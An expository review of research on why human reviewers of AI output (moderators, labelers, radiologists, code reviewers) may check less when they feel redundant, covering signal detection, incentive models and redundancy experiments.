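# Motivation and vigilance of human reviewers who suspect that AI makes them redundant

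## What reviewers check, and what it means to feel redundant

Human review of AI output means that a person checks, corrects or approves what an AI system has produced before others rely on it. Companies use it in content moderation, data labeling, medicine and programming. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main safeguard, but they warn that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. A reviewer can approve nearly everything without reading it.

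Here, a reviewer is anyone who checks, corrects or approves the output of an AI system or another worker. *Perceived redundancy* is a reviewer's belief that their checking is not needed. It seems plausible that this belief makes reviewers check less and miss more errors, but this is hard to show because several other causes lead to the same missed errors, and few researchers have tested the effect of the belief itself.

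### What the work consists of

Content moderators review the posts that software sends them. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, one AI model predicts whether a post breaks a rule, and a second system deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Each moderator works through a queue, deciding whether each post stays up and recording any policy it violates. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of possible bullying, where the right decision depends on how two people know each other.

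Data labelers often start from a label suggested by an AI and either keep it or change it, which is called pre-annotation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people do this with carbon dioxide figures from tables in company reports. A labeler can err by keeping a wrong suggestion or by changing a correct one.

Radiologists may read a scan that software has already marked or scored, and must decide whether the patient needs further tests. In breast cancer screening, only about 3 to 5 cases in 1,000 are cancers (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*). Two radiologists often read the same images, and in some clinics the second can see what the first marked. A radiologist who sees the software's marks is in much the same position as that second reader.

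Code reviewers decide whether a change to a program is good enough to accept. Increasingly, these changes come from coding agents, AI systems that plan the work, edit the files and run the tests on their own. A reviewer can read the code line by line, try out a few functions, or just see whether the program runs. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people about their everyday use of AI. One described checking a few functions and moving on without reading the code.

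In all of these jobs, approving usually takes less work than objecting. That alone can lower the quality of review, whatever the reviewer believes. When Beck and colleagues required people to correct each AI error they flagged, people accepted more of the wrong suggestions.

### Three beliefs that go by one name

A reviewer can believe that *the check adds nothing* because the AI is right so often that looking will rarely change the result. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Since this belief is about the AI's error rate, effort should fall most where the AI seems most reliable and recover after a visible mistake. Another interviewee did report becoming more careful after an AI cited a nonexistent article. However, these are a few people's recollections, and the interviews could not show whether the renewed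 care lasted.

The experiment by Beck and colleagues comes somewhat closer to a measurement. They surveyed people's attitudes toward AI a week before the labeling task, and those who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably. But the survey measured general opinions of AI rather than people's beliefs about their own checks. The researchers also did not try to change those opinions, so skeptics may have differed from enthusiasts in other ways that affected how well they caught errors.

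The belief that *the work is ignored* is about the organization. A moderator might think the AI is wrong one time in ten and still see no point in objecting, because a supervisor or a rule will overturn the objection. Ordinary quality procedures could cause this belief. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), five labelers tagged each quotation from a set of community conversations, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. One labeler's answer therefore changed the result only when the other four split evenly. The rule is sensible, and the researchers did not ask what labelers thought of it, but a labeler who knew it could reasonably conclude that care over any single quotation seldom matters. Seeing an objection take effect might restore this person's effort, but finding more AI errors would not.

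*Fear of replacement* is about the future, so a reviewer can feel it while believing that today's check is useful and heeded. Content moderators have concrete grounds for this fear. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that their decisions also train the software. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* set out a plan to need less human review wherever AI could easily take over. In March 2026, Bloomberg published *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* described layoffs among outside contractors. Meta says that people will keep making the most complex and consequential decisions.

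This fear could raise or lower effort. A moderator who expects to lose the job may stop caring, especially if each careful decision helps train the replacement. Another may work harder in the hope of staying. A third may object more often to look needed, without necessarily catching more errors. The news from Meta shows that the threat is real, but these accounts include no measurements of what moderators believed or how well they worked.

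The same news can lead to more than one of these beliefs. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, AI systems in early tests caught more than twice as much content offering or seeking sex as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. One moderator could conclude that checking the AI is pointless, and another that the job will be gone in a year. A survey with only the question "do you feel redundant?" would not distinguish the two, even though what helps one might not help the other.

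### How much a careless review can hide

Suppose an AI system processes 10,000 items and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 100 in the results, while one who catches 40% leaves 300. Both check all 10,000 items, and a description of the process would list both under "human review".

A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of real errors they flag. It should be reported with the *false alarm rate*, the share of correct items they wrongly flag, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Beyond Accuracy*, where language models rather than people reviewed recommendations. The models caught nearly every planted error, but the strictest of them also rejected between 58% and 96% of the correct recommendations, depending on how detailed an account of the work was attached.

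Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two properties of the reviewer that underlie the two rates. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer tells errors from correct items. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer requires before objecting. Chen and colleagues describe sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look, and the criterion as where the reviewer draws the line between them.

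The distinction matters because reviewers can end up with a detection rate of 40% in different ways. Suppose the careful reviewer in the example wrongly flags 2% of the 9,500 correct items, producing 190 false alarms. The other three rows of the table show ways that reviewer could get worse.

| How the reviewer works | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
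| Reads every item with care | 400 | 100 | 190 |
| Reads every item, but objects only when nearly certain | 200 | 300 | about 8 |
| Reads every item, but is worse at telling errors from correct items | 200 | 300 | 190 |
| Reads half the items with care and approves the rest unread | 200 | 300 | 95 |

(The figure of 8 assumes the standard model, in which the apparent evidence of error follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct items and one for errors.)

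The last row is probably closest to what people picture when they imagine a reviewer who has given up. It is also the hardest to diagnose, because the usual formulas make the reviewer appear to have lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed on the items actually read. Klein and Feltmate (2025) make the same point in *The vigilance decrement* about people who stop attending for part of a long watch. An employer who knows only the detection rate cannot tell the last three rows apart, a limitation that Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) stress in *Beyond detection rate* for research on attention in general. Employers often lack even the detection rate, since nobody knows how many errors the AI made. One way to find out is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the queue as a test.

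### When the reviewer is right

A reviewer who thinks the check adds little may be correct. In the example above, the careful reviewer reads 25 items for every error caught. If the AI made 10 errors in 10,000 items instead of 500, the same reviewer would catch 8 of them, or one for every 1,250 items read, and would flag about 200 correct items. If each of those flags led to a wrong "correction", the review would add more errors than it removed.

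Lower effort is not always a mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people matched their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. The researchers consider it unnecessary and burdensome to check every action of a capable agent. In automation research, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a proposal to judge people's monitoring against an optimal rate, which need not be 100%.

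But a reviewer who correctly believes that the AI is accurate on average can still be wrong about the items that matter. Many posts reach Meta's moderators because the software could not settle them, so its accuracy across the whole platform is a poor guide to its accuracy in their queue. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a usually reliable system that confidently reports a low risk of cancer when given a kind of image unlike those it learned from. A radiologist who skips a scan also saves only a few minutes, while the patient bears the consequences of a missed tumor.

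### Other causes of the same missed errors

*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little because it has been reliable. This is a close neighbor of the belief that the check adds nothing, but complacency is a way of behaving, and the belief is only one thing that might lie behind it. Competing work is another. In research that Merritt and colleagues review, operators with several tasks became complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable, while for operators with a single task its reliability made no difference. They add that workload can pull attention away from a system even when the person does not much trust it. (Social loafing, which is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, is a further neighbor.)

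*Automation bias* is accepting an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. The definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring algorithms, covers both overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alert and following the machine when it is wrong. In an experiment mentioned in *Black Box Warning*, radiologists misclassified mammograms when what they took to be an AI program suggested the wrong answer. Someone who feels indispensable can also make this mistake. The labelers studied by Schroeder and colleagues largely adopted the AI's suggestions, yet they worked no faster than labelers without suggestions and failed no more of the questions that tested basic understanding. Agreement with the AI is therefore weak evidence that a person has stopped trying. Hiding the AI's verdict would remove automation bias, but it would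 not give a reviewer who thinks nobody reads the reports any more reason to be careful.

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's detection of rare signals over the course of a monitoring task. It develops over time, whereas a reviewer who finds the work pointless could be careless from the first item. In the founding experiments of 1948, which Klein and Feltmate recount, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay attention did nothing. The decrement is not entirely separate from motivation, however. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* relates an argument that much of the decline occurs because people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, for reasons of motivation and effort, and not because they become less able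 to see the signals.

The *low-prevalence effect*, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, is perhaps the hardest rival explanation to rule out. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people's criterion for reporting a target much stricter but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be overestimated, but its direction is hardly in doubt.

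As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and rarity by itself makes reviewers miss a larger share of them. The improvement also makes it more accurate to believe that the check adds little. A fall in detection after an upgrade therefore does not show that this belief caused it. To isolate the effect of the belief, a study would have to hold the error rate fixed and change only what reviewers think about their work. Reviewers can also expect few errors and still think them worth finding, just as airport screeners know that weapons are rare but understand why they are looking for them.

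Overload and lost skill are the remaining possible explanations for poor review. Mitchell and colleagues describe AI agents that produce material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it, and users who approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. More time or fewer items should help an overloaded reviewer, but would help much less if the reviewer's skills have faded. One programmer described losing skills to Dissanayake and colleagues after leaving all the coding to AI. A reviewer in that position could believe the check is vital, spend hours on it, and still miss the bug.

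## What economic and psychological theory predicts about effort

Psychologists studied how feeling unneeded affects people in groups long before AI output needed review. Economists later asked what an employer must pay someone to keep checking a machine that is nearly always right. Both lines of research predict that reviewers will put in less effort as AI improves, but for different reasons, and they suggest different ways to prevent it.

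### Feeling dispensable

Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, tested whether people try less hard when they think their group can succeed without them. In some tasks the best individual result counted as the group's score, and in others the worst did. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, describes a version in which pairs did an air-blowing task and each person believed they were either more able or less able than their partner. The abler partner tried harder when the best result counted, and the less able partner when the worst did, so people tried harder when their own result was likely to decide the pair's score.

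Kerr and Bruun found an effect of group size only in their second experiment. In the first, 189 students worked in groups of two, four or eight, and size made no difference to effort. Kerr and Bruun blamed a flaw in the procedure. They removed it for the second experiment, with 73 people, and effort fell as groups grew. Each person's output remained identifiable throughout, so anonymity could not explain the drop. They therefore called the effect free riding, to distinguish it from social loafing.

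Catching errors often resembles the task in which the best result counts. If three reviewers see the same item and any of them can block it, the most careful one determines whether a mistake gets through. A reviewer who thinks a colleague or the AI is better at spotting mistakes can be expected to try less hard, like the less able partner in that task. A reviewer who expects to notice kinds of error that the others miss doesn't have that reason to ease off.

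Shepperd also recounts an experiment that is closer to reviewing. People watched for signals on a television screen divided into quarters. Some believed that three others were watching the same quarter, and some believed that they had a quarter to themselves. Errors rose only among people who believed that they shared a quarter and that nobody could identify their answers. Being identifiable was enough to keep people who shared a quarter careful, but it was not enough in Kerr and Bruun's experiments. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why the results conflict, but the conflict matters for review because most employers can trace a decision to the person who made it.

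*Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure* (Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues, 1985) reports a contrary result from seven experiments with a panel of 100 students. People loafed in some of the experiments, but neither believing their effort was redundant nor being paid for performance affected how much they loafed. Only one of the seven experiments looked at redundancy, so the result is a reason for caution more than a refutation.

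Karau and Williams combined much of this research in their 1993 *collective effort model*. According to the model, people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help produce something they value. Their effort has to improve their own performance, their performance has to change the group's result, and the result has to matter to them. If any of these conditions fails, effort should fall.

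Each form of perceived redundancy weakens a different link between effort and a result the reviewer values. If the AI is almost always right, even an excellent check seldom changes the result. If a supervisor overrules objections, the reviewer can find an error but the result stays the same. Fear of replacement mostly lowers the value of a good result to the reviewer, who may not be there to benefit from it.

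These links are hard to separate in an experiment. Shepperd warned in 1993 that every study that had changed how much people's contributions were needed might also have changed what those contributions were worth. The same difficulty arises when an employer tells reviewers that an AI is nearly perfect, because they may conclude that a check will rarely find anything, or that the company does not think checking is important.

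The theory also predicts that effort can increase. In experiments by Williams and Karau that Shepperd describes, people who expected a partner to perform poorly worked harder to compensate, provided they cared about the joint result. By the same reasoning, reviewers who distrust an AI would check its work carefully, but only if they care whether the final output is right.

### When a check pays

A simple calculation shows how quickly the incentive to check can disappear. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that checking an item costs the reviewer *c* in time and effort, measured in dollars. The AI errs with probability *e*, a check finds an error with probability *d*, and the reviewer earns *b* for each error caught. On average a check earns *e* × *d* × *b*, so a reviewer who cares only about this reward will check only if

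*e* × *d* × *b* ≥ *c*.

Suppose a check costs the reviewer $0.50 and finds 80% of errors. If the AI's error rate is 5%, the bonus for each error caught has to be at least $12.50 for the reviewer to break even. If the AI becomes 50 times more reliable, with an error rate of 0.1%, the minimum bonus also rises 50-fold, to $625.

A moderator on an hourly wage may get no bonus, in which case the reward *b* consists of things like pride in the work, a colleague's respect or avoiding a reprimand. A rare catch may be more satisfying than a common one, but hardly 50 times more.

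Reviewers decide how much to check based on the error rate they believe the AI has. Someone who thinks it errs once in 1,000 items will see little reason to check, even if it actually errs once in 20. If reviewers also believe their work is ignored, the left-hand side must be multiplied by the probability that an objection stands. If supervisors overturn half of all valid objections and reviewers earn nothing for those, the bonus needed to motivate checking doubles.

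The same inequality shows whether the employer should want the check, once the harm done by an uncaught error takes the place of *b*. If an error costs the employer $100, a $0.50 check is worth $4 at a 5% error rate and only 8 cents at 0.1%. A reviewer who stops checking in the second case has done the employer a favor. If an error costs $100,000, the check is still worth $80 at the lower rate, and the reviewer who skips it for want of a bonus causes a serious loss. (The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would make checking less attractive in every case.)

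### What an employer has to pay

A reviewer would earn the $625 bonus for a caught error only once in every 1,250 items, so the employer would spend an average of $0.50 an item, the same as at the higher error rate. Paying for correct results instead would be prohibitively expensive, because almost every result is correct whether or not anyone checks it. A check raises an item's chance of being correct by only 0.08 percentage points, so to make checking worth $0.50 of effort, the employer would have to pay $625 for every correct item, including those the reviewer approved unread.

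Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, the AI fails rarely and unpredictably, the employer cannot observe effort, and pay depends on accuracy. As the AI's error rate falls, the pay needed to keep people checking rises in inverse proportion. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer may delay adopting the AI, do without the reviewer, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even where a person and an AI together would produce the best results.

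An important assumption here is that reviewers cannot predict where the AI will fail. Suppose an AI errs on 0.1% of items overall, but all its errors fall within a recognizable 2% of them. The error rate within that group is 5%, and a $12.50 bonus would again be enough in the illustration above.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that the problem extends beyond payment per correct answer to any scheme in which pay rises with the accuracy of the submitted answers and depends on nothing else about the work. Such schemes include random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers. When pay is a linear function of accuracy and the reviewer values every dollar equally, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*e*. With better-designed schemes, the lower limit for such a reviewer grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*e*,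 but still without bound.

This proof doesn't cover a bonus for catching errors, because that bonus depends on whether the AI was wrong. But few people would happily wait 1,250 items for a payment, and a reviewer who loses nothing for false alarms might as well flag everything. Yin and colleagues propose paying for performance on seeded errors, so that the reward doesn't depend on how often the AI makes errors on its own.

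AI can also make it harder to motivate workers outside review. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, model investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks and free rides on the AI. Employers who still want workers to make an effort may therefore have to pay them further above the minimum needed to attract them.

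It is uncertain how far these results apply to actual reviewers. Yin and colleagues assume that people know the AI's error rate, the payment rule and how much their effort improves detection, and that they choose their effort to maximize their own payoff. A moderator on a fixed wage may know none of these things and may check conscientiously anyway. The proofs show what paying for accuracy can achieve on its own, but not how much effort reviewers already make because they are conscientious.

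### Why better AI can mean less accurate decisions

In the contract models, the employer tries to keep effort up. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* examines what happens to accuracy if the employer lets people respond to a better AI as they like.

In the model, a recruiter must accept or reject a job candidate. An AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Scores follow the density *a* × *s*^(*a*−1) for good candidates and its mirror image, *a* × (1−*s*)^(*a*−1), for poor ones. *a* measures the AI's precision. When *a* = 1, the score carries no information about the candidate, and as *a* grows, the score comes closer to perfectly distinguishing good candidates from poor ones.

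The recruiter values a correct decision at 1. Examining a candidate guarantees a correct decision but takes effort *C*, which is measured on the same scale and is less than one half. Following the AI's score is better when the chance that it is wrong is smaller than *C*, so the recruiter examines a candidate only if the probability that the candidate is good, given the score, lies between *C* and 1−*C*.

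Greater precision makes the AI's advice better, but it also pushes more candidates outside that range, and the recruiter stops examining them. Dell'Acqua shows that joint accuracy is U-shaped as a result. For illustration, suppose that half the candidates are good and that *C* is 0.2. The model then gives these figures:

| AI's accuracy alone | Decisions left to the AI | Accuracy of recruiter and AI together |
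|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 65% | 10% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 40% | 96.0% |
| 88% | 74% | 96.3% |
| 97% | 94% | 98.8% |

The AI's own errors fall by half between the third and fourth rows, yet the joint result hardly changes because the recruiter has stopped checking most of the candidates. The recruiter is still better off in each successive row, since the effort saved outweighs any loss of accuracy. "Falling asleep" is therefore a sensible choice for the recruiter, but it becomes a problem if a bad hire harms the employer more than it harms the recruiter.

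The perfect score in the first row comes from assuming that a person who makes an effort is always right. Dell'Acqua notes that with fallible people the curve would look more like a J, with the best AI outperforming a person who had no help. Accuracy could still dip on the way there. The same assumption lies behind another of the model's results, that people who underrate the AI make more accurate decisions. They check more often, and in this model a check can only help. Where the AI is better than the person, overruling it could do harm. (Dell'Acqua also tested the main prediction in a field experiment with professional recruiters.)

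### Misjudging what the AI can do

Dell'Acqua's recruiter normally knows how good the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, consider workers who may misjudge it. The title refers to scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters.

In their model a worker divides a fixed number of hours among projects. Each project takes a setup time *t*₀ and then a review time *t*, which the worker chooses. The project fails with probability exp(−*αs* − *t*), where *s* is the scale of the AI and *α* is how much scale helps with this kind of work. The worker wants as many successes as possible and so maximizes

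(1 − exp(−*αs* − *t*)) / (*t* + *t*₀).

Workers know *s*, which they can infer from the AI's version or price, but they may misjudge *α*. If they judge it correctly, a larger AI leads them to spend less time on each project and complete more projects successfully. If they underestimate it, they still gain from a larger AI, but less than they could. If they overestimate it badly enough, a larger AI can reduce the number of successes (the "scaling paradox"), even below what they would achieve without AI.

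The table illustrates the result with invented numbers. In this example, the AI completes 20% of projects correctly by itself, and setup takes as long as a review that would catch 63% of errors (*t*₀ = 1). The table shows what a worker achieves in the time it takes to set up 100 projects.

| Worker's situation | Projects attempted | Share that succeed | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no AI | 47 | 68% | 32 |
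| Has the AI and judges it correctly | 55 | 64% | 36 |
| Has the AI and thinks it succeeds half the time | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Has the AI and thinks it is useless | 47 | 75% | 35 |

The overconfident worker in the third row stops reviewing altogether. But even the worker who judges the AI correctly has a lower success rate than the worker without AI, and makes up for this by attempting more projects. This is close to Dell'Acqua's result, although this model at first seems more favorable to AI. The worker who thinks the AI is useless has the highest success rate, which fits the correlation Beck and colleagues found between skepticism of AI and catching its errors.

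Whether 36 successes at a rate of 64% are better than 32 at 68% depends on how much harm a failure does. Qi and Wang give a failed project a payoff of zero, so a failure wastes only the time spent on it. With the numbers in the example, their worker should stop reviewing once the AI succeeds half the time. That would be a terrible rule for mammograms, though it may be reasonable for rough drafts of advertisements.

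In the model, the employer pays for the AI on every project and therefore wants fewer, more carefully reviewed projects than the worker would choose. This disagreement grows when workers overestimate the AI. It can shrink when they underestimate it somewhat, so an employer could profit from workers who are slightly too skeptical.

Both models hold the worker's ability fixed. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) lets skill develop within the model and finds that more AI assistance can then be counterproductive.

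### Fear of replacement

None of these models includes the prospect of losing the job, and here economic reasoning gives two opposite predictions.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's 1984 model, the threat of dismissal keeps people working. Employers cannot watch everyone all the time, but they sometimes catch a worker slacking and fire them. The threat works only if the job is better than what the worker could get elsewhere. It works less well if the job is likely to end soon for some other reason, because the worker then has less to lose.

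Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a moderator's job is worth $1,000 a month more than the next-best option. Slacking saves the moderator effort worth $300 a month but brings a 5% chance of dismissal each month. If the job would otherwise last two more years, dismissal would cost the moderator about $24,000. The expected loss from slacking is then about $1,200 a month, which is more than the $300 of effort it saves. If AI will take over in two months, the expected loss is only about $100 a month, so the moderator is better off slacking.

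The prediction reverses if the moderator thinks good work could save the job. Suppose the company will keep some of its moderators for another two years, and two months of careful work would raise this moderator's chance of staying from 20% to 25%. Those five percentage points are worth $1,200, twice the cost of the effort.

Whether the threat of redundancy raises or lowers a moderator's effort should depend on whether the moderator believes that performance affects who stays. Moderators have no reason to compete if the company announces that it will close the whole team, but they have a strong reason if it announces a smaller team without saying who will be in it. Any extra effort will go into whatever the company appears to measure. Moderators who expect the company to keep the fastest workers may rush and miss more errors, even though they are working harder.

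### Observations that would separate the predictions

An experiment could isolate the effect of reviewers' beliefs about the AI's error rate by giving two groups the same items and telling them different rates. The result would do little to decide between the theories, because nearly all of them predict that the group told the lower rate will check less.

A better way to separate the psychological theory from the economic one is to add a second checker and keep the reward for each catch the same. The economic theory predicts that effort will stay the same, because the bonus calculation hasn't changed. The collective effort model predicts that effort will fall, at least among reviewers who cared about the final result and now think someone else will protect it. Making each reviewer's record visible would then help show which of the older experiments is the better guide. If effort recovers,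 the reviewers resemble the people watching the screen; if not, they resemble Kerr and Bruun's groups.

Knowing which items people skip would also help. Dell'Acqua's recruiter ignores candidates the AI is confident about and still examines those it is unsure about. A reviewer who thinks that supervisors discard every objection has no reason to distinguish between the two and should neglect both. Comparing the time spent on each item with the AI's confidence could reveal this difference, which an average time per item would hide.

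Researchers can test the scaling paradox by giving reviewers accurate information about the AI. Reviewers who had overestimated it should then check more, and those who had underestimated it should check less. If reviewers with accurate beliefs still check too little for the employer's purposes, the incentives that Bastani and Cachon describe are the more likely cause.

To test the predictions about fear of replacement, researchers would need to tell one group of reviewers that their jobs will end whatever they do, and another that the best reviewers will stay. If the predictions are right, effort will fall in the first group and rise in the second. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, because reviewers in the second group might object more often just to look needed.

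## Experiments in which the work was already checked or done

The most direct way to make a check redundant is to have someone or something else do the same work. Researchers have done this with partners who work alongside the reviewer, partners who go first, robots and AI recommendations. People often checked less as a result, but not in every experiment. The exceptions help explain why effort falls in the others.

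### Two people watching one machine

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin simulate the control room of a chemical plant on a computer. Participants exchange coolant, do mental arithmetic to order chemicals, and monitor an automated system that diagnoses conditions in a series of reaction chambers. They must click on the raw readings to check a diagnosis, so the researchers can count checks instead of inferring effort from missed errors.

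*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) describes an experiment in which 46 people monitored an automated system. Those who were told that a crewmate was also monitoring it checked it less than those who worked alone, and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller in a third group, who also had a crewmate but expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report back on it.

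Two people who each check less might still check more between them than one person would. In 2016 Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* with 36 people, nearly all of them students, who saw 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. That conclusion is a little strong, since a study this small could easily miss a real gain of 13 checks, and the automation never failed, so nobody had an error to catch. Worryingly, though, people with partners checked slightly less as the session went on, while people alone checked slightly more.

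Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) did include failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the combined results of two partners were no better than those of one person working alone. When partners expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and these pairs did better than individuals.

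In the older experiments, being identifiable kept people careful when they shared a television screen but not when they worked in Kerr and Bruun's groups. People in the simulated control room behaved like the television watchers. The feedback can't have worked by making them feel needed, because their partner was still duplicating their checks. Apparently people will keep doing a check they have reason to think is unnecessary if they expect to hear how well they did it.

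### Seeing what the first inspector found

Reviewers of AI output usually do their work after the AI, and they can often see its verdict. Several experiments put people in the same position by having them check items after another inspector.

In an early experiment of this kind by Conte and Jacobs (*Redundant systems influences on performance*, 1997), people checked a document for errors. According to Cymek, the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable.

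Second checkers seem to judge a first checker's reliability by the results they see. Cymek describes an experiment by Bertović in which people looked for flaws in ultrasound images of a copper component that someone had already inspected. One group heard that the first inspector was highly experienced, and the other heard nothing about the inspector's experience. Both saw that the inspector had found only 66% of the flaws, and the two groups found flaws equally well. Telling reviewers that an AI is excellent may therefore have little effect if they keep finding its mistakes.

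Cymek and Manzey used the chemical plant task again in 2022 to compare blinded with unblinded review. Second inspectors checked as much as people working alone when they could not see their partner's ratings, but far less when they could see them and the partner was highly reliable. They did not put the effort they saved into their other task. Even so, two inspectors together found more defective products than one.

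In the 2024 experiments, Cymek removed the competing tasks. People searched grainy images resembling mammograms for the letter E and had to avoid mistaking F for it. The images were blurry except inside a small rectangle that moved with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image people looked at and for how long. Everyone saw the same 320 images, which contained only 36 targets in all. A colored frame warned people when they were taking too long.

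The blinded experiment had 60 participants. Those with a partner knew that someone else was inspecting the same images and that only the combined result would count. First and second inspectors each searched about as long and as thoroughly as people working alone, although Cymek had expected them to loaf. Inspectors with a partner also found slightly more targets, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

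In the unblinded experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were all correct for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked.

| | Seconds per image | Targets found, out of 9 | False alarms in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinded experiment** | | | |
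| One person alone | 8.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Two partners combined | 15.3 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| **Unblinded experiment** | | | |
| One person alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Two partners combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

(Targets found are an average over the session's four quarters in the blinded experiment and come from the last quarter in the unblinded one.)

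Second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors, but only slightly less than people working alone. The gap therefore seems to be due at least as much to first inspectors spending extra time as to second inspectors loafing. First inspectors may have taken more care because they expected someone to see their marks.

Second inspectors, who saw the marks, raised significantly fewer false alarms than either other group but found about as many targets as people working alone. Cymek suggests that they had adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target. They were also slightly more likely than first inspectors to say they had put in less effort than they would have alone, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, people know that they are easing off, and it may be possible to persuade them not to.

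In both experiments, two inspectors found nearly twice as many targets as one, and their combined time was also about twice as long. Two solo inspectors working independently, each finding 40% of the targets as in the blinded experiment, would find about 64% between them. The blinded partners found 71%. A second check was worth having here because a single inspector missed most of the targets.

Although the totals were similar, the experiments can't establish whether blinding makes a difference. Cymek ran them separately, with different people, and afterwards added up the results of partners who had never worked together. In the unblinded experiment, the combined score comes from the part of the session in which second inspectors saw no marks, so it indicates how a pair might do when a reliable first inspector suddenly stops noticing things. A normal unblinded pair, in which the second person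 sees the first person's real hits and misses, could do better or worse.

Second inspectors cut back sharply in the chemical plant but only a little here, and Cymek's best guess is that workload explains the difference. In the plant, people had other things to do, and they could quickly drop one task by relying on a partner's verdict. This fits the research on complacency that Merritt and colleagues review, where having several tasks made the same difference. If that is right, a moderator who also answers appeals and trains newcomers is at greater risk of cutting back than one who only reviews posts.

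### Checking after a robot

In all of those double checks, the first inspector was a person or appeared to be one. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced that person with an industrial robot arm called Panda. They describe an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls as fast with a robot as they did alone, but reported making less effort.

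The new task was quality control. The researchers analyzed the results of 42 students who looked for cracked components, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards, again using the mouse to bring each part of the image into focus. Some worked alone, while the others received boards that the robot appeared to have inspected already, with red squares around the defects it had found. They were supposed to find anything it had missed and remove any wrong marks.

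The robot's inspection was staged. Before the task, everyone watched it move a webcam over a tray of boards, and the students could hear it working behind a partition, but it had no software that could recognize a defect. The researchers had prepared the marks in advance. The marks covered all 24 defects in each of the first three blocks of 80 images, but only 19 of 24 in the last block.

People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average (85%), while people checking after the robot found 3.3 (66%). Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each image and spent about the same time on it, roughly 19 seconds at the start and 11 at the end. Both also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task.

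The robot's partners kept moving the mouse over the boards, but Cymek and colleagues think they paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, an employer could not detect the problem by recording time spent or checking that reviewers had opened every file. However, the researchers inferred the drop in attention from the missed defects and did not measure it.

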